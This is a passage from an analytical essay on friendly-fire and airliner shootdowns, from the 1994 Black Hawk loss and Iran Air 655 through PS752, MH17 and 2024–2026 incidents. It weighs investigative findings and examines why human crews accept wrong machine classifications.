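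The board's list mixes mistakes made that morning with long-standing habits. The old Mode 1 code, the missing handover and the "as required" entry were all routine, so an inspection on an uneventful day would have found them too. This supports an explanation based on gradual drift from procedure more than one based on a chain of individual lapses. On 14 April, however, the helicopters flew much deeper into the zone than on most flights, ahead of the fighters and with a new AWACS crew on watch.

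Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats the accident as a failure of control. In this model, commanders keep an operation safe by setting limits, checking what people do, and correcting their own understanding of the operation when it is wrong. Under this model, an accident can happen even when people follow their written procedures, if those procedures conflict and no senior commander finds out. The radios are the best evidence for this. The F-15s used frequency-hopping radios, and pilots had orders to switch to a simpler mode for certain listed aircraft that lacked them. The Black Hawks were not on the list, so an F-15 pilot who followed the orders exactly could not have talked to them.

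Helicopter pilots' complaints also failed to bring any change until after the shootdown. In October 1993, the pilots said that fighters were locking on to them too often and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots, according to testimony that Leveson and colleagues take from a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown.

The two theories differ over why the AWACS controllers did not share what they knew. Snook points to a broken console, which had forced the controller for the zone to sit apart from the en route controller. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side. They are probably right that the seating was not decisive, though controllers sitting together might have mentioned the helicopters in passing. The theories otherwise overlap a good deal, since Leveson also describes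 crews drifting toward more efficient habits. They differ mainly in the remedy. If drift is the problem, commanders need to make practice and rules match again, but on Leveson's account they must also look for rules that were never adequate.

Neither theory fully explains why the pilots acted so hastily. All three accounts were also written afterward to explain this one accident, so each could easily be made to fit it.

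### What GAO found and who was punished

GAO interviewed more than 160 people and judged the board's 42-day investigation extensive, but found gaps in the report. Besides making the error about Mode 1, the board had left out the pilots' duty to report to the Airborne Command Element because that officer already knew about the intercept. It had also repeated inaccurate testimony that the officer had no authority over engagements.

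About a week earlier, F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft had at first ignored several orders to stop from an officer in the same post, who had determined that the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone. The director of air operations then told the F-15 detachment's representative that this officer's word was final. GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the squadron, had been at that meeting, but officials said the order was well known among the fighter pilots. An explanation based on missing feedback does not fit this well, because commanders had noticed and corrected the earlier lapse, and the pilots still did not report.

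Officials also described an intense rivalry between the F-15 pilots and the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only fighter kill and were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The task force's commander thought the rivalry had contributed to the rush. That is plausible, but it is an opinion about motive, and the F-15 pilots' accounts don't help much because they changed while the pilots were under investigation. GAO concluded that the missing material would not have changed the board president's account of the causes, though it could have influenced the disciplinary cases.

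The military investigated 14 officers. Only the AWACS senior director faced a court-martial, for dereliction of duty, and was acquitted. The Air Force charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty but later dropped the charges. Both pilots and four officers aboard the AWACS received letters of reprimand, and three senior officers received milder letters. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff barred both pilots from flying for three years and three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years. GAO found no sign that senior officials had improperly influenced the disciplinary cases, but it could not rule this out because the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who had decided the cases.

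### "Tally two"

The lead pilot asked the wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman replied "Tally two" and later said this meant only that two helicopters were in sight, but the lead took it as agreement about the type. Because the request had already named a type, even a vague reply seemed to confirm it. If the lead had asked what the wingman saw, the wingman would have had to name a type or admit to not knowing. Fighter pilots also try to say as little as possible on the radio, which discouraged a second question.

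The wingman's rank may have made his reply sound more certain. He was a lieutenant colonel credited with shooting down a Hind in the Gulf War, though from too far away to see it, and the lead, a captain, could easily have taken his lack of objection as support. The wingman was flying under the lead's command and had heard him name the helicopter type. Each had some reason to rely on the other's judgment, as the gunners at Gela did when they heard their neighbors fire.

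The wingman's confirmation may not have affected the decision. The military judge who investigated the charges against the wingman concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the engagement before the wingman replied. In that case, the lead pilot had already committed to it based on one brief look.

The pilots expected an empty zone and interpreted each ambiguous result accordingly, despite warnings that should have made them doubt that expectation. An officer who ran the squadrons' weekly meetings testified to having told them repeatedly that any helicopter they picked up on radar was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations, and added, "It is better to miss a shot than be wrong." In the published timeline, neither pilot asks the AWACS about friendly helicopters.

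One F-15 pilot, not a computer, identified the Black Hawks as Hinds, and the other pilot did not challenge the identification. People can be as slow to question a colleague as they are to question software, so trust in the software is not the only possible reason that Patriot crews accepted a missile symbol nine years later.

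## Airliners taken for attackers, from Iran Air 655 to Flight PS752

Crews have also shot down neutral airliners after the same kinds of errors, although these cases are not fratricide. Airliners are in one respect harder to identify than friendly aircraft, because they cannot answer encrypted IFF challenges. In the best-documented case, the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's computer measured the aircraft's altitude correctly and showed it climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

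### Seven minutes from takeoff to impact

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, where the US Navy was protecting shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. The Navy's inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), describes why the crew had reason to fear an attack. Iraq had hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around 4 July.

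Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 6:47 a.m. UTC, 27 minutes late. *Vincennes* detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this to the dim lighting, a time-zone difference and the late departure.

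The airliner transmitted a single civil IFF code, in Mode 3, throughout the flight. But about three minutes after takeoff, the sailor in charge of identification saw a military Mode 2 code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14. The code appeared on a separate IFF console. This console received replies from the area where a track was when the operator selected it, and that area did not move with the aircraft. The sailor had selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the console was still picking up replies from the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

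The main Aegis computer, which matched replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode 2 code for the airliner. Another sailor challenged the aircraft again and got only the Mode 3 code. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3, so that reply did not rule out an F-14, but it should have made the crew less sure of the first reading.

Based on traffic alone, the aircraft was also more likely to be an airliner. Ten civil flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while Fogarty lists only eight F-14 patrols from there over roughly the previous week. The gunfight made a fighter more likely than usual, because Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a naval battle in April. But the crews' experience may have misled them. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.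 The ships chose which aircraft to challenge, so these figures don't measure the overall mix of traffic.

*Vincennes* broadcast repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, and nobody aboard the airliner answered. The pilot was busy with the climb and air traffic control, and was probably not listening. Some warnings were addressed to an "Iranian F-14" or "Iranian fighter", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, only one broadcast, made by the frigate USS *Sides* 40 seconds before the launch, was unmistakably meant for the airliner. The airliner's silence was therefore weak evidence that it was hostile.

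The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, announced that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The admiral in command agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. An officer called out that the contact might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. At 20 miles he held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from an F-14. *Vincennes* launched two missiles when the airliner was 10 miles away and hit it at 8 miles, killing all 290 people aboard.

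### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

In the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed reports over the crew's internal circuit, said the aircraft was descending. Three other crew members also believed this. The Aegis recordings show that the aircraft climbed continuously until the missile struck, and the altitude reports from its transponder confirm this. Even the ship's own radio warnings gave rising altitudes, from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

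| Distance from *Vincennes* | Height in the Aegis recording | Heights that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 and 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 and 7,800 feet |
| At missile impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. By this account, the coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking and expected it to dive, so he perceived a dive. He had also used every opening on the circuit to remind the officers of the aircraft, because he feared the gunboats were distracting them.

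The explanation is plausible, but the specialists reached it after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty says only that such distortion "may have played a major role". The inquiry also offers a simpler possibility. The coordinator may have read out distances that others heard as heights, or he may have confused the two himself. This fits the numbers well. He reportedly described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what a listener would infer from "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" after mistaking miles for thousands of feet. He also recalled the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

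Some of the low altitudes the crew remembered were probably from after the missile hit. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the hit, and Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered this figure as the altitude before the hit. Sailors who discussed the engagement afterward may also have influenced one another's memories.

Rogers later proposed another explanation based on track numbers. *Vincennes* first numbered the airliner 4474, but the data link changed this to 4131, the number *Sides* was using. According to Rogers, another ship then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft far to the southeast. Cox presents as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and was given the A-6's descent and speed. The recordings offer some support, since they show that at 6:52 an operator briefly selected a track numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448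 knots. Two sailors later recalled the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although the recording shows about 380.

*The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines this possibility using Fogarty's data. Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the A-6 could have appeared, as the U.S. Naval Institute points out, but he then waited, so a wrong answer could still have affected his final decision. A stronger objection is that the computer dropped the distant track about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, probably before the reports of a descent reached Rogers. The number change may have started the confusion, but it does not explain why the reports continued.

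### Correct data that nobody checked

The design of the displays made the error harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position, course and label, but not its current altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, a sailor had to read the number, remember it and compare it with a later reading. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended considering an "ascending" or "descending" indicator on the large screen. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude there and a way to make the IFF console follow the selected track.

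A better display would have helped only if someone had looked at it. The officer advising Rogers on air defense had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without checking it. He told investigators that he had worked with the sailors before and had no reason to doubt them. An indicator on the large screen would at least have shown the contradiction to several people at once.

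The case therefore differs from the Patriot shootdowns, in which the computer's own label was wrong. Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's main computer. However, the separate IFF console did mislead the crew and helped to produce the F-14 label.

Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, and argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". But Rogers had already delayed firing because one piece of evidence was missing, so he was evidently still weighing the evidence. A report that the aircraft was climbing and sending only a civil code might have made him wait longer.

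Crowe also told reporters that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. That standard put the burden of proof on the airliner's crew, who did not know that anyone doubted the plane's identity.

### The view from USS *Sides*

*Sides*, 18 miles away, received much of the same information over a data link. Its captain, David Carlson, noted that the aircraft was climbing, relatively slow and emitting no radar signals, and that no F-14 was known to have attacked a ship. He judged that it was not a threat. In his account, Carlson still thought it was an F-14, though Cox writes that he recognized it as an airliner. Sailors elsewhere in his combat information center had identified it as a civil flight from its IFF code, but he learned this only after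 the missiles had been launched.

Carlson had an easier decision than Rogers because the aircraft was going to pass *Sides* but was flying almost straight at *Vincennes*. Even so, with nobody reporting a dive, Carlson drew a different conclusion from the same data. He did not challenge Rogers because he assumed the more advanced cruiser had better information. He later accepted some responsibility for this.

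*Sides* had also aimed its missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. Carlson knew that Iranian military pilots usually turned away when an American ship did this, but airliners have no equipment to detect it. The aircraft did not react, as one would expect of an airliner, though a determined attacker might also have ignored the warning.

Critics of the inquiry argue that Rogers created much of the time pressure himself. *Vincennes* headed toward the gunboats at high speed for about half an hour and crossed into Iranian territorial waters, which the public version of Fogarty's findings omitted. Cox confirms the crossing and says it violated standing orders. The U.S. Naval Institute adds that the gunboats turned toward the cruiser only after Rogers had received permission to fire on them. If so, it was misleading to describe *Vincennes* as defending itself against approaching attackers, even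 if Rogers sincerely feared the aircraft.

The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports that Carlson publicly criticized the cruiser's conduct in 1989 and revealed that other crews called it "Robo Cruiser". Rogers continued to deny entering Iranian waters. Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that Crowe admitted the crossing in 1992 but denied a cover-up.

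The Navy disciplined no one. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air defense officer for passing on unchecked information, but the secretary of defense ordered him to withdraw it. Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently given what he had been told, and Crowe blamed Iran most of all for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle. But the inquiry found that the control tower had not warned the pilot of the fighting, and did not establish that the tower knew about it. The finding that Rogers acted prudently also leaves open whether he should have taken his ship into that position.

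### PS752 and a launcher facing the wrong way

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, and its air defense crews waited for the United States to strike back, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*. Later that morning, one of those crews shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

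The crew operated an SA-15, a vehicle that carries both a radar and missiles. The vehicle had moved at 4:54 a.m., and Iran's investigators say the crew then failed to align it correctly with north. Iran's 2020 *Factual Report* puts the error at 107 degrees, and the 2021 final report puts it at 105.

At about 6:14 a.m., the operator detected an object at a bearing of 250 degrees, west-southwest of the launcher, apparently flying northeast on a course of 52 degrees. Subtracting the 107-degree error gives a true bearing of 143 degrees, to the southeast, and a true course of 305 degrees, to the northwest. Such an error rotates the whole picture around the launcher but doesn't change an object's distance, speed or height, or whether it is approaching. PS752 was flying roughly toward the launcher, but the operator saw it coming from the west-southwest instead of the southeast, which would have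 hidden that it had just left the airport. An American attack from Iraq or the Persian Gulf could plausibly have come from the direction shown.

Iran says the operator tried to report the object to a coordination center but his message did not get through. He judged it a threat and fired 45 seconds after first detecting it. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes the rule he broke, which says an operator must not fire if he cannot reach the center and has received no order to fire. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) lists the unauthorized shot as the fourth error, after the misalignment, the failed communication and the misidentification.

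Under this procedure, an operator who heard nothing from headquarters was supposed to hold fire, the reverse of the command by negation used aboard *Gettysburg*. The Iranian rule was safer for airliners, but it worked only if an operator expecting an attack was willing to wait.

### What Canada disputes

Many of the dead were Canadian citizens or residents, and Canada's government appointed a forensic team to examine Iran's account. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team argues that such a large misalignment should have been obvious to the unit's immediate commanders. The team thinks it very likely that the unit had consulted them several times about earlier flights.

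According to FlightGlobal, four other flights took off from the same airport between 5:00 and 5:39 a.m., after the launcher had moved. A misaligned radar that detected them would have shown them in the wrong places too. If the unit was in contact with its commanders, comparing even one of these flights with the civil radar picture could have exposed the error. If it had no contact for more than an hour, its commanders had left an armed crew on its own near an open airport. Iran's explanation could therefore be true and still omit the commanders' most serious mistakes.

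Iran's investigation also did not specify what steps the operator took to distinguish an airliner from a threat, how well he had been trained or who supervised him. *Operator Action #1*, a section of the Canadian analysis, notes that Iran did not say where the coordination center was or how it fitted into the command structure. A civil-military center had PS752's flight data, but in *Command and Control Failures* the Canadian team found no evidence of whether anyone had sent the data to the missile unit. The data was the most useful information available, so the operator's mistake would be much harder to explain if someone had sent it.

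The Canadian team had no access to the launcher or its crew, so it could identify these gaps but not fill them. Its criticism of the commanders is persuasive because it depends mainly on Iran's own timeline and procedures.

### Isolated launchers and open airspace

A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. Bode and Watts include the loss among their cases of air defense failure. A Buk launch vehicle normally receives targets from a command post with a longer-range search radar, but it can also find and fire at aircraft by itself. The vehicle Russia had sent apparently operated alone. Its radar could track a large aircraft but could not identify it as an airliner on a published route.

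A Dutch court concluded in 2022 that the crew had probably believed they were firing at a military aircraft. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights also found this the most likely explanation and held Russia responsible. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization had found in May 2025 that Russia had violated international air law. None of the three bodies publicly established what the crew saw on their screens, so the launcher's isolation is a likely but unproven cause of the mistake.

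Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and Flight 17 was flying at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board found that Ukraine had enough reason to close it completely. A full closure would have kept the airliner out of range, whatever the missile crew believed.

Airspace also remained open on 25 December 2024, when Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 approached Grozny in southern Russia during a Ukrainian drone attack. Explosions damaged the aircraft, which crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said Russia had closed the airspace only after the aircraft was hit.

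In October 2025, Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten meters from the airliner. He linked the loss to Ukrainian drones and technical failures in Russia's air defenses. If the missiles were aimed at a drone, the operators may have identified their target correctly and still endangered an airliner they had not considered.

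## Allied aircraft in airspace full of drones and missiles, 2024 to 2026

Drones have also made it harder for crews to recognize friendly aircraft, because speed no longer distinguishes them from weapons as well as it did. A helicopter, a surveillance drone and a propeller-driven attack drone can all fly at about 200 kilometers an hour, while a returning fighter and a cruise missile can both fly at 800. Size is a somewhat better guide, since the American MQ-9 Reaper drone has a wingspan of 20 meters, several times that of a typical attack drone. But the strength of a radar echo depends on an aircraft's material and its angle to the radar as well as its size.

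Friendly aircraft may also answer to different commands. In early 2024, a US-led operation run from Bahrain and a European Union operation run from Greece were both protecting Red Sea shipping from the Houthis. *"Hesse" on fire*, in the German naval magazine marineforum, reports that France, Spain and Italy directed their own ships from their capitals. Each of the ten pairs among these five headquarters needs a way to exchange codes, flight plans and tracks, unless all five send them to a common center.

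Like airliners, friendly aircraft outside these arrangements may be unable to answer a ship's IFF challenge, so a missing reply is weaker evidence that a track is hostile. If a ship sees one silent friendly aircraft for every attacker, a silent track has a one in two chance of being hostile. With six silent friendly aircraft for every attacker, the chance falls to one in seven.

An attacker can also exploit the arrangements that protect friendly aircraft. If drones or fighters return by the same route every day, an enemy who has watched them can send a weapon along that route or at the same time. A crew that presumes everything on the route is friendly may then let the weapon through.

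### The *Hessen* fires at an American Reaper

According to Janes, the German frigate *Hessen* entered the southern Red Sea on 24 February 2024 to join the EU operation. Within days, it fired two missiles at a Reaper drone. Published dates for the shots range from 24 to 27 February; a US defense official gave Sprenger (2024) the 27 February date. Sprenger also reported that the drone was flying with its transponder off, but public accounts do not explain why.

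According to a German parliamentary briefing quoted by marineforum, the crew tried to identify the drone by calling it, but failed. *Hessen* then contacted its allies, but accounts differ on what it asked and whether anyone received the message. Defense ministry spokesperson Michael Stempfle said that the Germans had put a question to partners or allies in the area (Bruxelles2, 2024). The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* quotes him as saying that communications with other operators "didn't work". The parliamentary briefing mentions only that *Hessen* informed allied ships and aircraft about the drone.

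These differences affect how much the crew could infer. If every ally had checked its flights and replied that the drone was not its own, the crew would have had strong evidence that it was hostile, but if the question never got through, the lack of an answer was no evidence that the drone was hostile.

marineforum suggests that the American office responsible either lacked a clear picture or was not meant to have one, because the drone was flying for another agency. It adds that in some operations, US ships do not share their data-link picture with allies outside the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership to which Germany does not belong. The magazine gives no source for these suggestions. However, The Maritime Executive also points out that *Hessen* was outside the US-led operation's command and communications structure, so a failed query is easy to believe.

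Hostile drones were a real danger to *Hessen*, which shot down two of them 20 minutes apart on the evening of 27 February, according to Janes. But marineforum reports that the Reaper was flying at less than 500 kilometers an hour and passing the ship, not approaching it. At that speed, it would have needed more than six minutes to cover 50 kilometers, so the crew probably had time for more calls unless the Reaper was already close. Public accounts do not give its distance from the ship.

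A mistake would also have done less harm than shooting down a crewed aircraft, and the crew apparently knew that the target was a drone. A Reaper costs about $30 million, according to The American Legion (2026), but carries no crew. *Hessen*'s crew could therefore reasonably fire on weaker evidence than USS *Gettysburg*'s crew needed ten months later, when the cruiser fired on two Super Hornets.

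Both missiles missed. The parliamentary briefing attributes the misses to a technical error in one of the ship's radar systems and says the navy found the error quickly and could correct it immediately. marineforum describes an error in the fire-control solution, the calculation that guides a missile to its target, which could have resulted from the radar fault. It also notes that the SM-2 missile was designed for fast bombers and missiles coming straight at a ship, and is less likely to hit a target that passes far to one side.

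The repair may have taken longer than the briefing implies. According to marineforum, *Hessen* probably also missed the first of the two hostile drones with a shorter-range missile before hitting it with a gun.

The Reaper continued its mission undamaged. Stempfle told the German broadcaster DW that it "only became clear in hindsight" that the drone was not hostile. US Central Command (CENTCOM) and the EU began examining how to keep their forces from interfering with each other.

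### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM said Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defense ministry identified the unit responsible (Jennings, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026).

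Early rumors blamed a ground-based system such as Patriot. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, citing three people familiar with initial reports. A US official told the newspaper that one pilot had launched three missiles, according to EurAsian Times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources also believed at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. CENTCOM declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). CENTCOM's first statement is consistent with these reports, since fighters are part of a country's air defenses.

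Video supports the reports that a fighter was involved. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes footage of an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together in a clear sky. Nobody has confirmed that the footage is authentic, but TWZ judges that it shows a short-range engagement, probably with heat-seeking Sidewinder missiles. These give off no radar signal, so the American crews may not have known they were under attack until the missiles exploded.

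The Kuwaiti pilot had reason to expect an attack. A drone had killed six Americans at a base in Kuwait the day before, and more drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace. Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* cites reporting by Sean Naylor that the F-15Es were also defending Kuwait against drones. If so, the Kuwaiti and American pilots may have been hunting the same drones, and a ground controller could have directed the F/A-18 to the wrong contact.

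This could explain why the pilot approached the F-15Es, but not why the pilot failed to recognize them. An Iranian Shahed-type drone is about 3.5 meters long and has a propeller, while an F-15E is more than 19 meters long. Confusion with an Iranian MiG-29 is more plausible because both have two engines and two tail fins. Iranian jets were also a threat. A Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian Su-24 strike aircraft that week.

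A former F/A-18 pilot interviewed by TWZ still found the case "very strange". The former pilot thought a controller's error might have led the Kuwaiti pilot to see what he wanted to see, but found even that barely plausible. One accidental launch was conceivable, but not three. TWZ thought it highly improbable that anyone would mistake three F-15Es for Iranian jets at close range. However, the three mistakes were probably not independent. A pilot who had decided that the first F-15E was Iranian would have had little reason to judge the others differently, especially if they were flying together. The loss of the two Black Hawks in 1994 had already shown that pilots can misidentify aircraft even after a visual pass.

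TWZ also mentions another fighter pilot's speculation that the shots were deliberate, which it calls possible but hard to believe. Public accounts do not show whether the Kuwaiti pilot challenged the F-15Es by IFF, had the right codes or received instructions from a controller, so they cannot establish the cause.

Official reports since then have added little. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three F-15Es among 81 US aircraft lost or damaged but does not explain the misidentification. In late September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) described the investigation as still open.

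The Congressional Research Service counts four F-15Es lost in the war, three of them to friendly fire. The fourth went down over Iran in April and was reportedly flown by one of the pilots shot down over Kuwait (The Aviationist, *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown*, 2026). The ratio is a poor guide to how often friendly fire occurred, because one Kuwaiti pilot probably caused all three losses. The Service's list may also miss friendly-fire incidents involving drones, since it includes at least 45 lost Reapers without breaking them down by cause.

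### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

The F-16 lost on 4 December 2026 was the first American fighter to go down in the conflict in months, according to Slayton. CENTCOM's first statement that night said only that the pilot had ejected near the coast of Oman and been rescued. The cause was under investigation, according to Reuters' *US F-16 pilot in good condition after fighter downed near Iran* (2026).

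The next day, The New York Times reported that the leading theory was friendly fire from a second F-16 and the alternative was an Iranian missile. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) relays this report and a statement from Iran's military blaming the crash on American misidentification. The statement is modest evidence against an Iranian missile, because Iran would have had good reason to claim the jet if it had hit it.

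On 6 December, CENTCOM made a preliminary finding that another US aircraft was responsible. This supports the leading theory, but CENTCOM did not specify the type of aircraft or say that a weapon had hit the F-16. Slayton says it is unclear whether one did. The pilot could have ejected before a missile arrived, as the crew of one of *Gettysburg*'s targets did.

CENTCOM added that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches toward commercial shipping and American forces. The other aircraft's crew may therefore have been looking for drones or missiles. CENTCOM has not said what they thought the F-16 was, whether its IFF was working, whether another unit had identified it, or who authorized the engagement. No public account of this loss or the one over Kuwait reports that automatic classification played a part.

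Divisions between allies are a less likely explanation here than in the other two cases, because two American aircraft should have had the same encrypted IFF keys and access to the same flight plans. A full investigation is still under way.

### The drone that reached Tower 22

In crowded airspace, crews can also miss an attacker while watching a friendly aircraft. On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people.

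The next day, unnamed officials told AP that American forces might have mistaken the drone for a US one returning to the base, and had therefore not tried to shoot it down. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* gave a similar account. Later preliminary findings, which UAS Vision republished, appeared to contradict this, suggesting that the drone had flown too low to detect.

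The Army's investigation doesn't fully support either account. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a redacted copy and reconstructed the minutes before the attack. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team in the operations center was following an American drone at the end of a surveillance flight. A minute later, the radar screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the team was watching the friendly drone come in to land and had a powerful camera trained on it. The attacking drone exploded at 5:35.

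Investigators concluded that the team had failed to "interrogate or assess" the unknown object, which is different from misidentifying it as friendly. But members of the team said they had not seen a drone, only two objects they judged to be birds or too far away to matter. If one of those objects was the drone, the team did assess it, but incorrectly. Their radars did not classify objects as drones, so a tired night crew had to make that judgment. The Army withheld more than half of the report, and the public part does not resolve the discrepancy.

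Public accounts do not establish that the two drones followed the same route, but the friendly drone's return probably helped the attacker even if they did not. Soldiers told investigators that watching it land might have distracted them, and the militia may have timed its attack for that moment.

Even if the soldiers had identified the drone correctly, they could not have shot it down, because Tower 22 had only electronic systems for disabling drones or disrupting their flight. Four months earlier, Army Central, the command responsible for Army operations in the region, had refused the base an air defense system that could shoot down drones. Investigators found that only one was available and that troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployments. The base had also asked for a better radar but did not get one.

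The watch team could still have ordered everyone to take cover. That order requires much less certainty than firing a missile, since a false alarm harms no friendly aircraft. If every bird set off an alarm, soldiers would soon start ignoring them, but that morning the team had more evidence than a radar contact. About 90 minutes before the strike, an intelligence report had warned that militias were discussing an attack on US forces in the area, and the base's second-in-command had told the team to stay vigilant.

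An enlisted leader ran the night shift instead of an officer, and investigators found that the team "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". They also blamed inadequate drills, confusion about responsibilities and accumulated exhaustion. The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and added training.

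## Why operators rarely challenge the machine's classification

In 2003, Patriot crews fired on a British Tornado and a Navy F/A-18 because missile symbols appeared on their screens. There are four main explanations for why crews accept such symbols. One is automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. Another is that relying on the label is reasonable, because it is usually right, the crew has no better information, and delay could kill them. The system's design may also be at fault if it hides the reasons for a label and gives operators few ways to intervene. Finally, commanders may have trained and ordered crews to follow the system's classification.

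One accident can have all four causes, but the causes predict different behavior. A biased operator would accept a wrong label despite seeing good evidence against it, while an operator who was relying on the label reasonably would then reject it. If design or command is the main cause, the same operator should behave differently with another console or under other orders.

### Cases in which crews held fire

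Investigators mostly study crews who fired. In every shootdown that began with a wrong label, somebody accepted the label or failed to stop the system, so these cases cannot show how often crews reject wrong labels. Suppose software labels 100 friendly aircraft as missiles and crews reject 95 of the labels. Investigators then have five shootdowns to study, and in all five the crew accepted the label. If crews had rejected only five labels, investigators would have 95 shootdowns to study, and the crew would have accepted the label in all of those too.

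Public records of refusals are scarce. The clearest comes from the night Patriot shot down the F/A-18. Officers at a battery farther south delayed an order to launch to examine the flight data, and a second F/A-18 survived. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's automatic mode had trouble classifying and identifying tracks. It is unclear whether operators stopped those engagements, the computer corrected itself, or the aircraft were lucky.

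The 2003 shootdowns can show how a crew comes to accept a wrong label, but they do not establish that crews usually do, because there is no count of the wrong labels. If four friendly aircraft carried a missile label long enough for a crew to fire, the two that were shot down mean that crews accepted half of the labels. If 40 did, crews accepted 5 percent. Soldiers in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had seen so many false missiles that they were trying to work out how to recognize them, which suggests that they often doubted the symbols.

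Selection can also hide the opposite mistake, in which a crew rejects a correct label. The crew may then be hit, and investigators would treat the case as a failed defense. No such case is known from the 2003 campaign, because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending.

### The culture Hawley found in Patriot units

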